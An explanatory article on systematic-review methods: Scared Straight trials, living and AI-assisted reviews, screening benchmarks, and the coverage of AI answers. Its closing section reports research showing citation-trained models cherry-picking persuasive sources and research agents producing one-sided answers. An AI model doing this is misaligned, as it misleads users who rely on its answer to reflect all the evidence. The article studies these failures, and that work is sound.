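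The total depends on the size of effect the analyst hopes to detect, which is another choice that can change the conclusion. Suppose 10% of untreated patients die. Researchers need about 6,400 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 8%, but only about 860 for a fall to 5%. If a review has 3,200 patients and a p-value of 0.02, an analyst who chose the smaller effect has half the patients needed and must call the result inconclusive, while one who chose the larger effect has more than enough and can call it significant.

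Cumpston and Flemyng, in guidance last revised in 2023, discourage such methods in updated Cochrane reviews, except where researchers have planned a series of studies in advance. One argument for this is that a trial's organisers can stop recruiting when the results cross a threshold, but reviewers usually can't control whether anyone runs another trial. A doctor may also care more about the best current estimate and its uncertainty than about whether it has passed a test. The problem remains, though, because many readers will still treat a confidence interval that excludes "no effect" as proof.

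ALL-IN meta-analysis, a newer approach, needs no planned total. Trial teams share patient data continuously, and analysts can update the result at any time. The analyst turns each batch of data into an e-value, a number that would average at most 1 if the treatment did nothing, and multiplies the e-values together as data arrive. If the treatment does nothing, the chance that the running product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often analysts check it. However, analysts usually need more data to reach a firm conclusion than they would with a single test at the end.

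### Planning before the results exist

*Prospective, collaborative approaches to meta-analysis* (Seidler, Godolphin and colleagues, 2026), a revised *Handbook* chapter, covers ALL-IN and several other methods. In a prospective meta-analysis, reviewers find trials that are still running and decide which ones qualify before anyone knows their results. This keeps reviewers from choosing inclusion criteria to suit the results, which registration alone doesn't prevent in an ordinary review because the reviewers may already know what the trials found. A living review has some of the same protection because its rules predate the trials it adds later, provided that the team doesn't rewrite them to suit the new results. Heron and colleagues recommend recording any change in a new version of the protocol before starting the next update.

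Working with trial teams can also reduce the wait for publication. During the pandemic, the World Health Organization set up a group to combine trials of COVID-19 treatments in this way for its guidelines. In a related method called FAME, reviewers track ongoing trials to work out when a pooled result would first be reliable, so they can plan one well-timed analysis. Both methods depend on trial teams cooperating, and Seidler and colleagues report that Cochrane has published few such reviews.

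Guidance on living reviews has improved since the pandemic. A PRISMA extension for reporting them came out in November 2024, and Cochrane added a chapter on conducting them to its *Handbook* in November 2026. Compliance may also be improving. Golob and colleagues looked at ten living reviews from 2025 and early 2026, five of them from Cochrane. Four of the Cochrane reviews and one of the others met all the criteria for needing to be living, but these numbers are very small.

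Shared infrastructure could remove some of the repeated work that wore teams out. Cochrane is a partner in DESTINY, a project building AI-assisted repositories of studies on climate and health that many review teams could use. Cochrane is also exploring ways for living reviews to publish their datasets more often. Readers could then see a new trial's results before the authors and editors finish updating the text, but someone would still have to find the trial, check it and enter the data.

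## Do the methods work outside medicine?

Reviewers of research on schools, crime or conservation have as much reason to pick convenient studies as medical reviewers do. They usually have fewer trials, though, and less agreement about what to measure. Several organisations have adapted medicine's methods for these fields.

The Campbell Collaboration, named after the psychologist Donald T. Campbell, is the closest equivalent to Cochrane outside medicine. According to the US Office of Justice Programs, it started in 2000 with reviews of education, social welfare, and crime and justice. It now also covers subjects such as international development, disability and climate. Campbell reviewers are more willing than Cochrane's to include non-randomised studies, because many social programmes have never had a randomised trial.

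The EPPI Centre in London grew out of a database of education and welfare evaluations that Ann Oakley began to plan in 1992, according to the centre's *History of systematic reviews*. Its reviewers address all kinds of questions, not only whether something works, and can include any type of study. A review of school meals might therefore include interviews with pupils, which a Cochrane review of a treatment's effects would normally leave out.

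The What Works Clearinghouse, run by the US Department of Education, rates individual studies. Its *Study Review Protocol* covers studies it finds through systematic searches and those that applicants for federal grants cite as evidence. If a randomised trial loses too many participants, its researchers must show that the remaining groups were alike at the start. Even then, under an older version of the rules, the trial can only meet the standards "with reservations". Cochrane reviewers rate all the evidence on an outcome together, whereas a reader can't learn from one study's good rating how many other studies disagree.

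The Collaboration for Environmental Evidence covers questions such as whether protected areas slow deforestation. It asks reviewers to test their searches against a list of papers they already know are relevant, and lets a second screener check only a sample of the records. Many of its teams publish systematic maps, which catalogue the studies on a broad subject without pooling their results.

### Scared Straight

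In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences in New Jersey began trying to frighten visiting teenagers out of crime with aggressive talks, which often included exaggerated stories of rape and murder. A 1979 television documentary, *Scared Straight*, reported that 16 of 17 young offenders had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. More than 30 American jurisdictions copied the programme, which was cheap and gave prisoners a chance to do some good.

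The film had no comparison group, so viewers could not tell what would have happened without the prison visit. In a later trial of the same programme, 89% of the teenagers who did not visit the prison committed no new offence in six months. At a steady rate of offending, about 94% of them would have committed none in the first three months, the same share as in the film. The teenagers in the film may have had worse records, though.

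Anthony Petrosino, an American criminologist, and his colleagues looked for every randomised trial of such visits. They first published their review in 2002 and searched again up to December 2011. The original search produced 487 citations, according to the Cochrane version, *'Scared straight' and other juvenile awareness programs for preventing juvenile delinquency*. Thirty were evaluations, and nine of those assigned participants at random or by alternation. The nine trials had 946 participants, almost all boys. The updated search found no new trials.

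Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues (2013), in *Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency*, give these results for the share of each group that got into trouble again:

| Trial | Visited a prison | Did not visit | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 1967 | 43% | 17% | 3.75 |
| Illinois, 1979 | 17% | 12% | 1.51 |
| Virginia, 1981 | 41% | 39% | 1.09 |
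| Texas, 1981 | 36–39% | 28% | 1.48 |
| New Jersey, 1982 | 41% | 11% | 5.45 |
| California, 1983 | 81% | 67% | 2.09 |

A second Michigan trial found almost no difference (odds ratio 1.05). The other two trials did not report the share who reoffended, and neither found a benefit. Pooling the seven gave an odds ratio of 1.72 (95% confidence interval 1.13 to 2.62). At that ratio, if 30% of teenagers would reoffend without a visit, about 42% would after one.

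The trials had flaws. In New Jersey, only eight of the 11 agencies that referred teenagers assigned them correctly, but without that trial the odds ratio was still 1.47 (1.03 to 2.11). The case for harm depends heavily on two small trials. Leaving out both New Jersey and the 1967 Michigan trial reduces the odds ratio to about 1.35 (0.92 to 1.96) under a fixed-effect model. Dropping trials because of their results would be a bad rule for a review, but the calculation suggests that the evidence against a large benefit is stronger than the evidence of harm.

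Testimonials would have made the programme look effective. In the Illinois trial, all the participants, parents and teachers who answered surveys supported it, although more of the visitors than the controls later had contact with the police.

Van der Put, Boekhout van Solinge and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Awareness Programs on Juvenile Delinquency*, used broader inclusion criteria and reached a milder conclusion, though, like the first team, they did not find that the programmes reduce crime. They added non-randomised studies and programmes in which former prisoners visit schools, and they counted attitudes and other risk factors as outcomes. Across 13 studies, the average effect was close to zero (0.10 standard deviations) and not significant, while antisocial attitudes improved by 0.46. Combining attitudes with offences can hide harm. In the California trial, the teenagers who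 visited prison did better on all eight measures of attitude, yet more of them were arrested.

### What happened to the prison visits

The programmes continued despite the evidence. Petrosino and colleagues report that after the California trial, officials ended the evaluation and kept the programme. In Illinois, the researchers who ran the 1979 trial had advised against continuing the visits. But in 2003, a year after the first version of the review, the state's governor signed a law requiring Chicago's schools to identify students at risk of crime and offer them prison tours.

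The television series *Beyond Scared Straight* brought the idea back to a wide audience in 2011. Its creator, Arnold Shapiro, who had also produced the original film, objected that the trials were old and the programmes had changed. Petrosino and colleagues replied that results had not improved over time in the trials they pooled. But the latest of those trials came out in 1983, so this is weak evidence about newer programmes. The reviewers also doubted that a government agency would pay for another trial of something most researchers think is useless or harmful, which makes the objection hard to settle.

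In 2026 Costa Rica's president, Laura Fernández, proposed taking students from vulnerable communities to a new high-security prison to deter them from joining gangs. Murillo (2026), in *Visitas a cárceles aumentan la delincuencia juvenil, advierte MEP*, reports that experts at the education ministry opposed the plan, citing international reviews that had found no consistent benefit and warned of possible harm. Martinez (2026), in *Expertos del MEP alertan*, reports that the education minister, who had at first supported the visits, replied that nobody had yet made a formal decision. Araya (2026), in *Ministro de Educación reconoce que visitas a cárceles están “lejos de cumplirse”*, reports that in September he said "nobody learns through fear" and that the plan was far from happening.

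This is some evidence that reviews can influence policy, since the experts used them to argue against the plan. In July the minister said their document would be one input to the ministry's analysis. But he did not mention it in his reported remarks in September, and he may have had other reasons to retreat. *¿La cárcel como lección?* (Montero Salazar, 2026) reports that a television programme tracked down young people who had visited a Costa Rican prison 11 years earlier. Like the 1979 film, such a follow-up can't show what would have happened to them without the visit.

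### Why social research is harder to review

A medical reviewer can find most trials in a few large databases, but Petrosino's team needed sources from criminology, education, psychology, social work and government. Seven of the nine trials came from an earlier project, for which Petrosino had searched 29 journals by hand and written to more than 200 researchers and 100 research centres. Five of the nine had appeared only in government documents or dissertations, so a search limited to journals would have missed most of the trials.

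Social scientists also have no equivalent of medicine's widely used subject headings for every programme. The team searched for "scared straight" and for combinations such as "rap session" or "speak out" with "inmate" or "lifer". They left out terms for randomisation and checked the study designs themselves. This gave them more to read, but they would not miss a trial because its abstract did not mention its design.

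The programmes varied more than doses of a drug do. One group of boys toured a reformatory twice, while another lived as inmates for 13 hours. Some prisoners shouted at their visitors and others gave a fairly ordinary lesson. Researchers counted arrests, police contacts or court cases, and followed participants for between three months and two years. The team had planned to analyse how many participants reoffended, how often, how seriously and how soon. Too many figures were missing, so they could pool only how many had reoffended by the first follow-up.

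Education reviewers often find that hardly any studies meet their criteria. In 2007 Kwang Suk Yoon and colleagues looked for evidence on whether training teachers improves their pupils' results in reading, mathematics and science. Of the more than 1,300 potentially relevant studies they identified, nine met the What Works Clearinghouse's standards. All nine concerned primary schools. The training in them averaged 49 hours and would have moved an average pupil up by about 21 percentile points.

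Many of the 1,300 were probably irrelevant rather than badly designed. Even so, a head teacher at a secondary school would learn almost nothing from the result. Reviewers can loosen the criteria and rate the evidence from the extra studies as less certain, as in GRADE. This would not have changed the direction of the answer for prison visits. Petrosino and colleagues cite a 1996 meta-analysis of 15 evaluations, some without randomisation, in which participants were slightly more likely to reoffend. The meta-analysis probably shared several trials with their review, so it is only partly independent.

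### What works for whom?

Ray Pawson, a British sociologist, argued in 2002 that reviewers ask the wrong question when they average the results of social programmes. A programme works only if it changes how people reason or what they can do, and whether it does so depends on their circumstances. Pawson's alternative, realist synthesis, aims to explain what works for whom, in what circumstances and by what mechanism.

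A realist reviewer of prison visits would start by writing down the theory behind them. For the visits to work, the visit has to frighten the teenager, the fear has to last, and the teenager has to remember it when tempted and expect to be caught. The reviewer would then look for evidence on each step, from any kind of study, and compare cases where it held with cases where it failed. They would also test rival theories, such as the Costa Rican experts' suggestion that treating poor children as likely criminals could itself push them towards crime.

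Petrosino and colleagues accept that their review cannot explain why the visits failed, because the trials did not measure the steps between the visits and their outcomes. The average may also hide differences between participants. In California, the programme did worse with the most seriously delinquent boys.

Realist reviewers choose many of their studies for their relevance to a theory, so they can favor studies that suit their argument. They can also invent a mechanism to explain almost any pattern of results. Under published standards for realist reviews, reviewers should explain how they searched for and selected studies, which helps readers check for biased selection but does not prevent it.

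Statistical reviewers can also ask Pawson's question if they have enough studies. Van der Put and colleagues tested whether results depended on features such as confrontation, being locked in a cell or counselling, and found no significant differences. With only 13 studies, they could easily have missed real differences, and testing many features also makes false positives more likely.

### Will it work here?

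The philosopher Nancy Cartwright accepts that a good trial can show a programme worked somewhere, but argues that this is only a small part of the case that it will work elsewhere. In a 2012 book, Cartwright and Jeremy Hardie discuss a nutrition programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that gave mothers advice and extra food for their children. A similar programme in Bangladesh had little effect. One explanation is that in many Bangladeshi households the husband bought the food and his mother decided who ate it, so advising the child's mother changed less.

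More trials in Tamil Nadu would have made the estimate more precise without revealing this difference. Policy makers needed to know who controls the food, and a review limited to trials of the programme might leave that out.

The same argument applies to harm. All nine prison trials took place in eight US states between 1967 and 1992. They measured ordinary offending, while Costa Rica was concerned about recruitment into organised crime. The results could therefore be different in Costa Rica. Petrosino and colleagues say that anyone proposing such a programme should show how it differs from those in the trials and then test it rigorously. This is a sensible requirement when the existing evidence points to harm.

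### Rules still need judgement

Martyn Hammersley, a British education researcher, objected in 2001 to the idea that following explicit procedures makes reviewers objective. He argued that judging a study takes knowledge of the subject that nobody can fully write down as rules. He thought systematic reviewers risk giving their conclusions more authority than they deserve by presenting them as the output of a neutral procedure.

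The poor agreement between people using risk-of-bias tools supports Hammersley's point about judgement, and so does the prison review. Petrosino's team first defined a serious loss of participants as 25% or more, then dropped that definition. One person screened the citations, and two of its members had already published an article concluding that the visits were harmful.

Readers know all this because the review discloses it, and that disclosure is the best reply to Hammersley. They can also check the arithmetic. The text gives a fixed-effect odds ratio of 1.68, but the plot gives 1.64, as does a recalculation from the plot's seven trials. The difference does not affect the conclusion.

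Audits of review quality have a similar problem. The International Initiative for Impact Evaluation, which funds and collects research on development, rates its confidence in the review by Petrosino and colleagues as "high". That rating applies to how the team carried out the review. The underlying trials were weaker, and seven of the nine did not explain how they concealed the assignment of participants. In environmental science, Bethan O'Leary and colleagues reported in 2016 that many reviews used unreliable methods, and that those following the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence's guidelines scored better. The higher scores are partly a result of the scoring method, which gave credit for many of the steps the guidelines require. Some of the auditors were also involved with the Collaboration.

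### Who uses the reviews?

The What Works Clearinghouse influences policy unusually directly, because its staff check studies cited in competitions for federal grants. There is much less evidence that teachers use it. In Education Next's *Meet the Three Teachers Who Use the “What Works Clearinghouse”*, a writer who has trained teachers and school leaders since the last century reports never having met a teacher who did. When federal education research came under threat in early 2025, a professional society asked its members for examples of research that had made a real difference to schools. Tyler and Drew write in *The most important lesson from 20 years of federally funded educational RCTs* (2026) that there were hardly any. Both articles are opinion pieces, not surveys of use.

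The contracts that the Trump administration cancelled in February 2025 reportedly included the Clearinghouse (Education Week, *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes 'Sledgehammer' to Education Department Contracts*, 2025). Its parent, the Institute of Education Sciences, lost 170 of its 192 staff within about a year. The US Government Accountability Office's *Institute of Education Sciences* (2026) found that the institute later had to rehire some of them and still had no strategic plan. The Clearinghouse still completed 271 study reviews between October 2025 and early February 2026, according to Education Research Report's *What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) new study reviews* (2026).

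## How well do AI systems carry out a systematic review?

A shortage of labour is one of the main reasons that living reviews lapse and other reviews are already old when published. Large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, could do much of the reading, and reviewers have long used simpler software to help with it. *Faster yet Reliable Systematic Reviews with AI* (Tahmasebi, Eisele-Metzger and Gartlehner, 2026) cites a 2022 survey of 253 people who produce reviews and guidelines, 89% of whom had used an automation tool. Respondents often stopped using the tools, and the biggest barrier was not knowing how well a tool performed.

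### Searching

An LLM can write a Boolean search for a reviewer to run. It can also be part of a research tool such as Elicit or Undermind, which takes a question in ordinary language and returns a list of papers. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development* (2026) reports that LLMs can write the search commands but can't yet search or screen reliably enough on their own for a systematic review.

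Many of these tools use semantic search, which ranks papers by how close their meaning is to the question. Semantic search can find papers that use unexpected words, but the ranking has no natural cutoff, so recall depends on how many results the tool keeps.

Elicit claims that one of its semantic searches finds 95% of the studies in the finished review. According to the AI Search Evidence Wiki, a librarian's summary of the research, independent tests found that Elicit had higher precision but lower recall than the searches behind completed reviews, and that repeated searches gave different results. The tests may have used older versions of Elicit or kept fewer results. The company accepts that semantic search is less transparent and reproducible than keyword search, and now offers both.

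Repeated runs of an AI search tool can return the same studies and still miss others. Suppose there are 50 relevant studies and the tool has an 80% chance of finding each one on any run. Two runs will find about 40 each, with about 32 in common, and combining them will give about 48. But if the tool cannot access a database that holds ten of the studies, every run may find the same 40. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at a Texas medical library, warned in The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool* that AI gives a "false sense that everything has been searched".

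Access can also limit which papers a system reads in full. *ReviewPilot* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that handles a review from search to data extraction. In a trial run on biomedical uses of LLMs, the system took up to 1,000 results from each of three sources and got exactly 3,000, so it probably left out other matches. It then failed to obtain 336 of the 1,705 papers it had selected, or 20%. Researchers can add missing papers by hand, but only if they notice that the papers are missing.

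### Why accuracy is a poor measure of screening

Most tests of AI in systematic reviews have concerned screening, and many report misleading figures. *LLM4SCREENLIT* (Madeyski, Kitchenham and Shepperd, 2025) reanalysed a test in which 172 of about 4,500 records were relevant. Of two small, older models, the one that found no relevant records had the higher accuracy. Gemma 7B rejected every record and was 96.2% accurate, whereas Llama 3.1 8B found 82 of the 172 relevant records but was only 91.8% accurate because it also kept 281 irrelevant ones.

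Madeyski and colleagues recommend reporting the share of relevant studies lost, along with a score that penalizes each lost study as heavily as ten irrelevant records kept. That weight may still be too low. In their example, rejecting every record would add 1,720 penalty points, while sending every record to a person would add about 4,320. Reviewers willing to screen everything by hand must think one relevant study is worth reading at least 25 irrelevant records.

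Of the 29 papers that the team checked, only seven gave full counts of right and wrong decisions. Five claimed that AI saved work, but none of these estimated the harm from the studies it missed.

Tests can also mislead if they contain too many relevant records. A model that keeps 95% of relevant records and 5% of irrelevant ones has a precision of 95% if half the records are relevant, but only 16% if one in 100 is. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* found such a drop with models from 2024 and earlier. The best precision was 93% on a balanced set of 800 records, but no more than 10% on about 120,000 real search results.

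### Screening results from 2026

In *SciLitBench*, Zabaleta and Lin (2026) tested 22 models that anyone can download. They used the 42,981 records from a single review of research on automating reviews. Spelling out the inclusion and exclusion criteria in the instructions improved the models' average score by 29%. The best method combined the votes of several models. It found every relevant record in the test set, with a precision of 27.5%, and cut the number of records people had to read by about 90%.

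That perfect recall came from a small test. Only 52 of the 2,000 records that the researchers labelled by hand were relevant, and not all of those 52 were in the test set. Zabaleta and Lin then applied the method to the other 40,981 records. It kept 4,165, of which 1,767 were relevant. When they checked a random 500 of the 36,816 rejected records, they found two relevant ones. At that rate (0.4%), the method would have missed about 147 relevant records in total, giving a recall of about 92%. Because this estimate depends on just two misses, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 77% to 99%.

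ReviewPilot's developers tested newer but inexpensive models in October 2026 on 5,614 records about infectious diseases, of which experts had judged 854 relevant. They compared their system with a single simple prompt. Their main measure, macro F1, gives equal weight to performance on relevant and irrelevant records, and ReviewPilot scored higher with all three models. They did not report recall for relevant records, but their other figures imply it:

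| Model | Recall, ReviewPilot | Recall, simple prompt | Left to read, ReviewPilot | Left to read, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6-luna | 89% | 91% | 27% | 35% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 87% | 95% | 26% | 45% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 91% | 97% | 29% | 54% |

ReviewPilot left people fewer records to read but missed more relevant ones every time. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their main measure doesn't isolate missed studies. They also refined the system using scores on these same records and ran each test only once, so it may do worse on a new review.

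With ReviewPilot, the models missed 9% to 13% of the relevant records. In the earlier trial of human screeners, one person missed 13% and two people working together missed 3%. The records were different, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests using a model like these as a second screener rather than the only one. If their mistakes were unrelated, a person who misses 13% and a model that misses 11% would together miss about 1.4%. The real figure would probably be higher, as it was for two people.

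### otto-SR

The boldest claims come from otto-SR, a system built by a team led by Christian Cao, a medical student at the University of Toronto. In June 2025 the team described it as covering a review from search to analysis with "superhuman performance", according to otto-SR's *Automating Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*. The revised abstract of the team's paper, *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models*, drops both claims but keeps these results:

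| Measure | Test material | otto-SR | Human researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant records kept (recall) | 32,357 records, 5 reviews | 96.7% | 81.7% |
| Irrelevant records rejected | The same records | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| Extracted data correct | 4,495 data points, 7 reviews | 93.1% | 79.7% |

If a search returned 5,000 records and 50 of them were relevant, otto-SR would keep about 48 relevant records and 104 irrelevant ones at these rates. A pair of human screeners would keep about 41 relevant records and 94 irrelevant ones.

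For screening, the team treated the original reviewers' final decisions as the correct answers, so the test partly measured how well an outsider could predict those decisions from the written criteria. The human screeners were graduate-level researchers who may not have known how the original team interpreted vague criteria. They missed 18% of the relevant studies, six times the share that pairs of screeners missed in the earlier trial, although the two studies may not have counted the same stages of screening. Experts on the topic might have done much better. The models' training data may also have included the published reviews, with their lists of included studies.

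The comparison on data extraction is fairer. Judges who did not know the source of each answer rechecked the original reviewers' data to decide what was correct. The human researchers got 20% of the data points wrong. They were probably not unusually careless, since Xu and colleagues found that 17% were wrong in published reviews of side effects.

The team also used otto-SR to repeat and update all 12 Cochrane reviews in one issue, with 146,276 records. The system found 114 eligible studies, while the original reviews had included 64. In two reviews the main result became statistically significant, and in one it stopped being significant.

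Some of the 50 extra studies may have appeared after the original searches, so Cochrane's reviewers had not necessarily missed nearly half the evidence. According to the first version of the abstract, they had probably missed a median of two studies per review. Two people checked the system's selections and data before the team pooled them, so the new results are not the work of AI alone. It is also unclear whether the new results are closer to the truth, since the added trials could be biased or fabricated.

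otto-SR starts from a list of records that a person uploads, so nobody tested its ability to search. Justin Clark, of Bond University in Australia, was initially excited by the paper, but he told Nature, in a news story excerpted by Price (2025), that the system "only does two of the big tasks of a review". He said it did not design the review, search for studies, assess risk of bias, analyse the data or write up the results. The team has since added risk-of-bias assessment.

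Outsiders can't easily check these results because, according to UBC Wiki's *Otto-SR*, the developers have not released the system publicly. It used GPT-4.1 and o3-mini for screening and extraction. Both models date from early 2025, so a version with current models might well do better.

### Extracting data

Performance depends heavily on what the model has to extract. In SciLitBench, models identified a paper's year of publication with 97% accuracy, but they did much worse at labeling the computational methods it used. The overlap between their labels and the researchers' was 0.37. Overlap is the number of labels that both chose divided by the number that either chose, so if each picks three labels and they agree on two, it is 0.5. Even the strongest models recovered only 30% of the evaluation results that researchers had recorded and 25% of the papers' stated limitations.

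A reviewer needs both a study's sample size and its limitations to judge it. A model that reliably copies sample sizes but misses most of the limitations could make weak studies look better than they are. However, SciLitBench covers only one review on an unusual topic, and clinical trials report their main results in a more standard form.

Some disagreements between models and researchers are about interpretation. *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) compared two researchers with models on ten papers about digital health. The researchers agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.93 and with DeepSeek V3.1 at about 0.75. But the researchers had discussed what the questions meant, and the prompts did not include everything they had agreed on. The system also skipped tables and figures, where papers often report their most important numbers.

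ReviewPilot gives a quotation from the paper for each value, so people can check it. With gpt-6-luna, 71% of its answers were fully correct and came with a quotation that was in the paper, compared with 53% for the simple prompt. A real quotation doesn't always support the answer, so someone still has to read it.

### Risk of bias and synthesis

The otto-SR team reports very high agreement between the system's risk-of-bias ratings and the reference ratings. Agreement, measured with a weighted form of Gwet's coefficient, was 0.98 for RoB 2, 0.95 for a scale for observational studies and 0.74 for a tool for studies of diagnostic tests. These values can't be compared with the kappa of 0.16 among the four human raters who used RoB 2 without preparation, because kappa is a different measure. The team also did not test human researchers on this task.

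The AI Search Evidence Wiki summarizes the research more pessimistically, concluding that general-purpose LLMs have not shown enough agreement to rate risk of bias on their own. Combining them with human raters may help with simple checklists, but helps much less when the judgement depends on context. A purpose-built system like otto-SR may do better than a general chatbot.

An AI rater could reduce one kind of bias if it judged every trial by the same standard, whatever the result. But it could also have picked up from its training data the common belief that a drug works, and be more lenient with trials that support that belief. Researchers could test for this by changing a trial's reported results but not its methods, then asking the AI to rate it again.

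In synthesis, deciding which results belong together and what they show is harder than the arithmetic. *MetaSyn* (2026) tests AI systems on the whole review process, using 422 meta-analyses from Nature Portfolio journals. The systems retrieve studies from a collection of 140,585 articles, screen them and write a report, which the researchers compare with the published paper. The researchers concluded in June that current systems were "far from perfect".

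The collection was built by searching PubMed for the titles of the included studies, so finding the right studies there was probably easier than in a real search. But a system that differs from the published paper isn't always wrong. There can be many defensible ways to run one meta-analysis, as the 9,216 comparisons of two alcohol drugs showed.

### Testing AI inside real reviews

Cochrane is testing AI tools on reviews that are still in progress, which avoids the risk that a model has already seen the answers. *Cochrane evaluation of (Semi-) Automated Review Methods (CESAR)* (Gartlehner, Banda and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan. In 10 to 15 updates of Cochrane reviews, researchers will compare people working alone, people working with AI, and AI alone on three tasks: screening abstracts, screening full texts and extracting data. The design is borrowed from drug trials in which several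 treatments share one control group and researchers can drop or add treatments along the way.

The first two tools are Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, which Cochrane chose from 48 submissions. In a presentation on the study, Gartlehner disclosed that RTI International, one of his two employers, has owned a stake in Nested Knowledge since 2024. He has no personal financial interest in either tool.

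The researchers will run each fully automated task ten times in one day to see whether recall is stable. They will also trace how errors affect the meta-analysis and the certainty of the evidence. They will drop a tool if its recall in screening is below 80%, or if the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is below 95%. The second rule is more lenient when there is little data. Under that rule, they would keep a tool that finds 17 of 20 relevant studies (interval 62% to 97%) but drop one that finds 170 of 200 (about 79% to 90%).

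Cochrane expected results in late 2026, but none had appeared by early December. Rupa Sarkar, Cochrane's editor-in-chief since March, wrote in Nature's *Why AI can't be trusted to write scientific reviews* (2026) that each review had so far taken longer with AI than by hand, partly because both the tools and their users needed long training. The extra time could shrink as teams gain experience.

Sarkar also worries that private companies developed most of the tools and keep their workings secret, so nobody can examine whether a tool tends to favour one drug company's trials. She would prefer developers to build shared databases that people check, instead of automating one review at a time. Separate teams reviewing malaria treatments for children and for adults could then use the same screened studies and extracted data.

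CESAR does not test searching or risk-of-bias ratings, so even good results on it would not show whether AI can find the studies for a review.

### What reviewers are allowed to automate

In November 2025 Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence jointly published Flemyng (2025), *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis*. It supports the aims of the RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis) recommendations. Under Cochrane's policy, authors can use AI if they can demonstrate that it won't compromise the review's rigour or integrity, and they remain responsible for the result.

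Farhad Shokraneh, a specialist in systematic reviews, complained to The New Republic that the RAISE recommendations told people what to do but not how to do it. New RAISE guidance from March 2026 is more specific, placing each use of AI in one of five categories, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". For example, reviewers may use AI search agents such as Undermind and Elicit to explore a subject early on, but not for the formal search. They may have an LLM draft a protocol, but a person must check all of it.

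Another category covers AI output that reviewers may use only after testing the tool within their own review. This condition is hard to meet for screening. Suppose a search returns 10,000 records, of which 1% are relevant, and the team screens 1,000 by hand to test a model. That sample will contain about ten relevant records. Even if the model finds all ten, the 95% confidence interval for the share of relevant records it misses extends up to 31%. To bring that limit down to 5%, the team would have to screen about 7,200 records by hand to collect about 72 relevant ones, and the model would have to find them all.

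## What would it take to require AI answers to cover all relevant evidence?

Most people who ask an AI system what the research says get a few paragraphs with links, and the obvious way to check the answer is to open the links. Suppose the company in the earlier migraine example had published all ten of its trials, five showing two fewer headache days a month and five showing no benefit. An AI answer cites four of the favourable trials and one of the others, and reports every number correctly. A reader who opens all five links will find no mistakes, but the average benefit is 1.6 days in those trials and 1 day across all ten. The reader can't tell from the answer that the other five trials exist.

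Developers noticed this problem soon after they began training models to cite sources. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes an OpenAI system that searched the web and collected quotations to support its answers. People compared pairs of answers, using the quotations to judge accuracy, and the training rewarded the kind they preferred. The paper warns that this procedure rewards cherry-picking references that raters will find convincing. The system already showed signs of this, because it usually accepted whatever a question assumed. OpenAI added on its website that citations would eventually not be enough to judge accuracy, because a sufficiently capable model would pick persuasive sources over representative ones.

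*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a similar system from DeepMind. Software checked that each quotation matched its source word for word. On one set of factual questions, raters judged 80% of the best version's answers both plausible and supported by the quotation. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, 59% of answers passed the same test, but only 22% were truthful and informative. For example, GopherCite answered that drinking Red Bull gives you "wings", and accurately quoted a page about the company's slogan. The researchers also point out that a cited study can seem convincing to someone who doesn't know that several others failed to replicate it.

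### One-sided answers

Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *DeepTRACE*, tested public AI search tools and "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. They asked leading questions on debated topics and counted an answer as one-sided unless it included statements both for and against. GPT-5's deep research mode gave one-sided reports 55% of the time, You.com's 63%, and Copilot's 95%. A single opposing sentence was enough to pass, so some of the other reports may also have been badly skewed. Citation accuracy, an easier test, ranged from 40% to 80% across systems. Newer versions of these 2025 products may do better.

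Even the order of search results can make an answer one-sided. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search Shapes Conclusions*, gave an open-source research agent the same documents on each of 36 contested claims, but listed the supporting documents first in some runs and the opposing ones first in others. Each document had a score between −1 (against the claim) and 1 (for it). After the agent had picked two documents, the average score of what it had read differed by 0.58 between the two orders. In 49% of runs, the documents it had read fell into a different category (for, against or neutral) from the full set.

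Two documents are very few, and the gap was smaller (0.24) on medical questions where the agents read up to four studies. But what the agents read early also influenced what they searched for later. On the contested claims, both runs in each pair started with the same query, but by the fourth round their queries differed in 64% of the pairs.

An answer can also mention an opposing study without making clear that the study disagrees. *Citing Less Critically* (2026) compared sentences in which researchers cited earlier work with sentences that language models wrote in their place. About 19% of the researchers' citations contrasted the cited work with something else. In background sections, the models wrote about half as many contrasting citations as the researchers.

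### What a coverage score measures

Some researchers now score coverage separately from citation accuracy, including those who built OpenScholar, a system from the research institute Ai2 and the University of Washington that answers questions using 45 million open-access papers. Ai2's *Synthesizing scientific literature with retrieval-augmented LMs* (2026) announced OpenScholar's publication in Nature. According to Nature Asia's *Improving AI-guided reviews of scientific literature* (2026), OpenScholar's citations were about as accurate as human experts', while the older model GPT-4o invented citations 78% to 90% of the time.

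Judges preferred OpenScholar's answers to experts' answers in about 50% to 70% of comparisons. According to Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’*, the paper attributes this mainly to greater breadth and depth. But the two versions of OpenScholar averaged 706 and 1,447 words per answer, while the experts averaged 424. Longer answers usually cover more. If developers train a system on such preferences, though, it may learn to write at length whether or not it has found the important studies.

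Every coverage score depends on an answer key. The OpenScholar team's benchmark compares answers with rubrics and model answers written by experts. According to Ai2, the experts spent about an hour on each of the 108 answers in one part of the benchmark. A perfect score on that part would mean that a system had covered what an expert could in an hour, which is much less than all the evidence.

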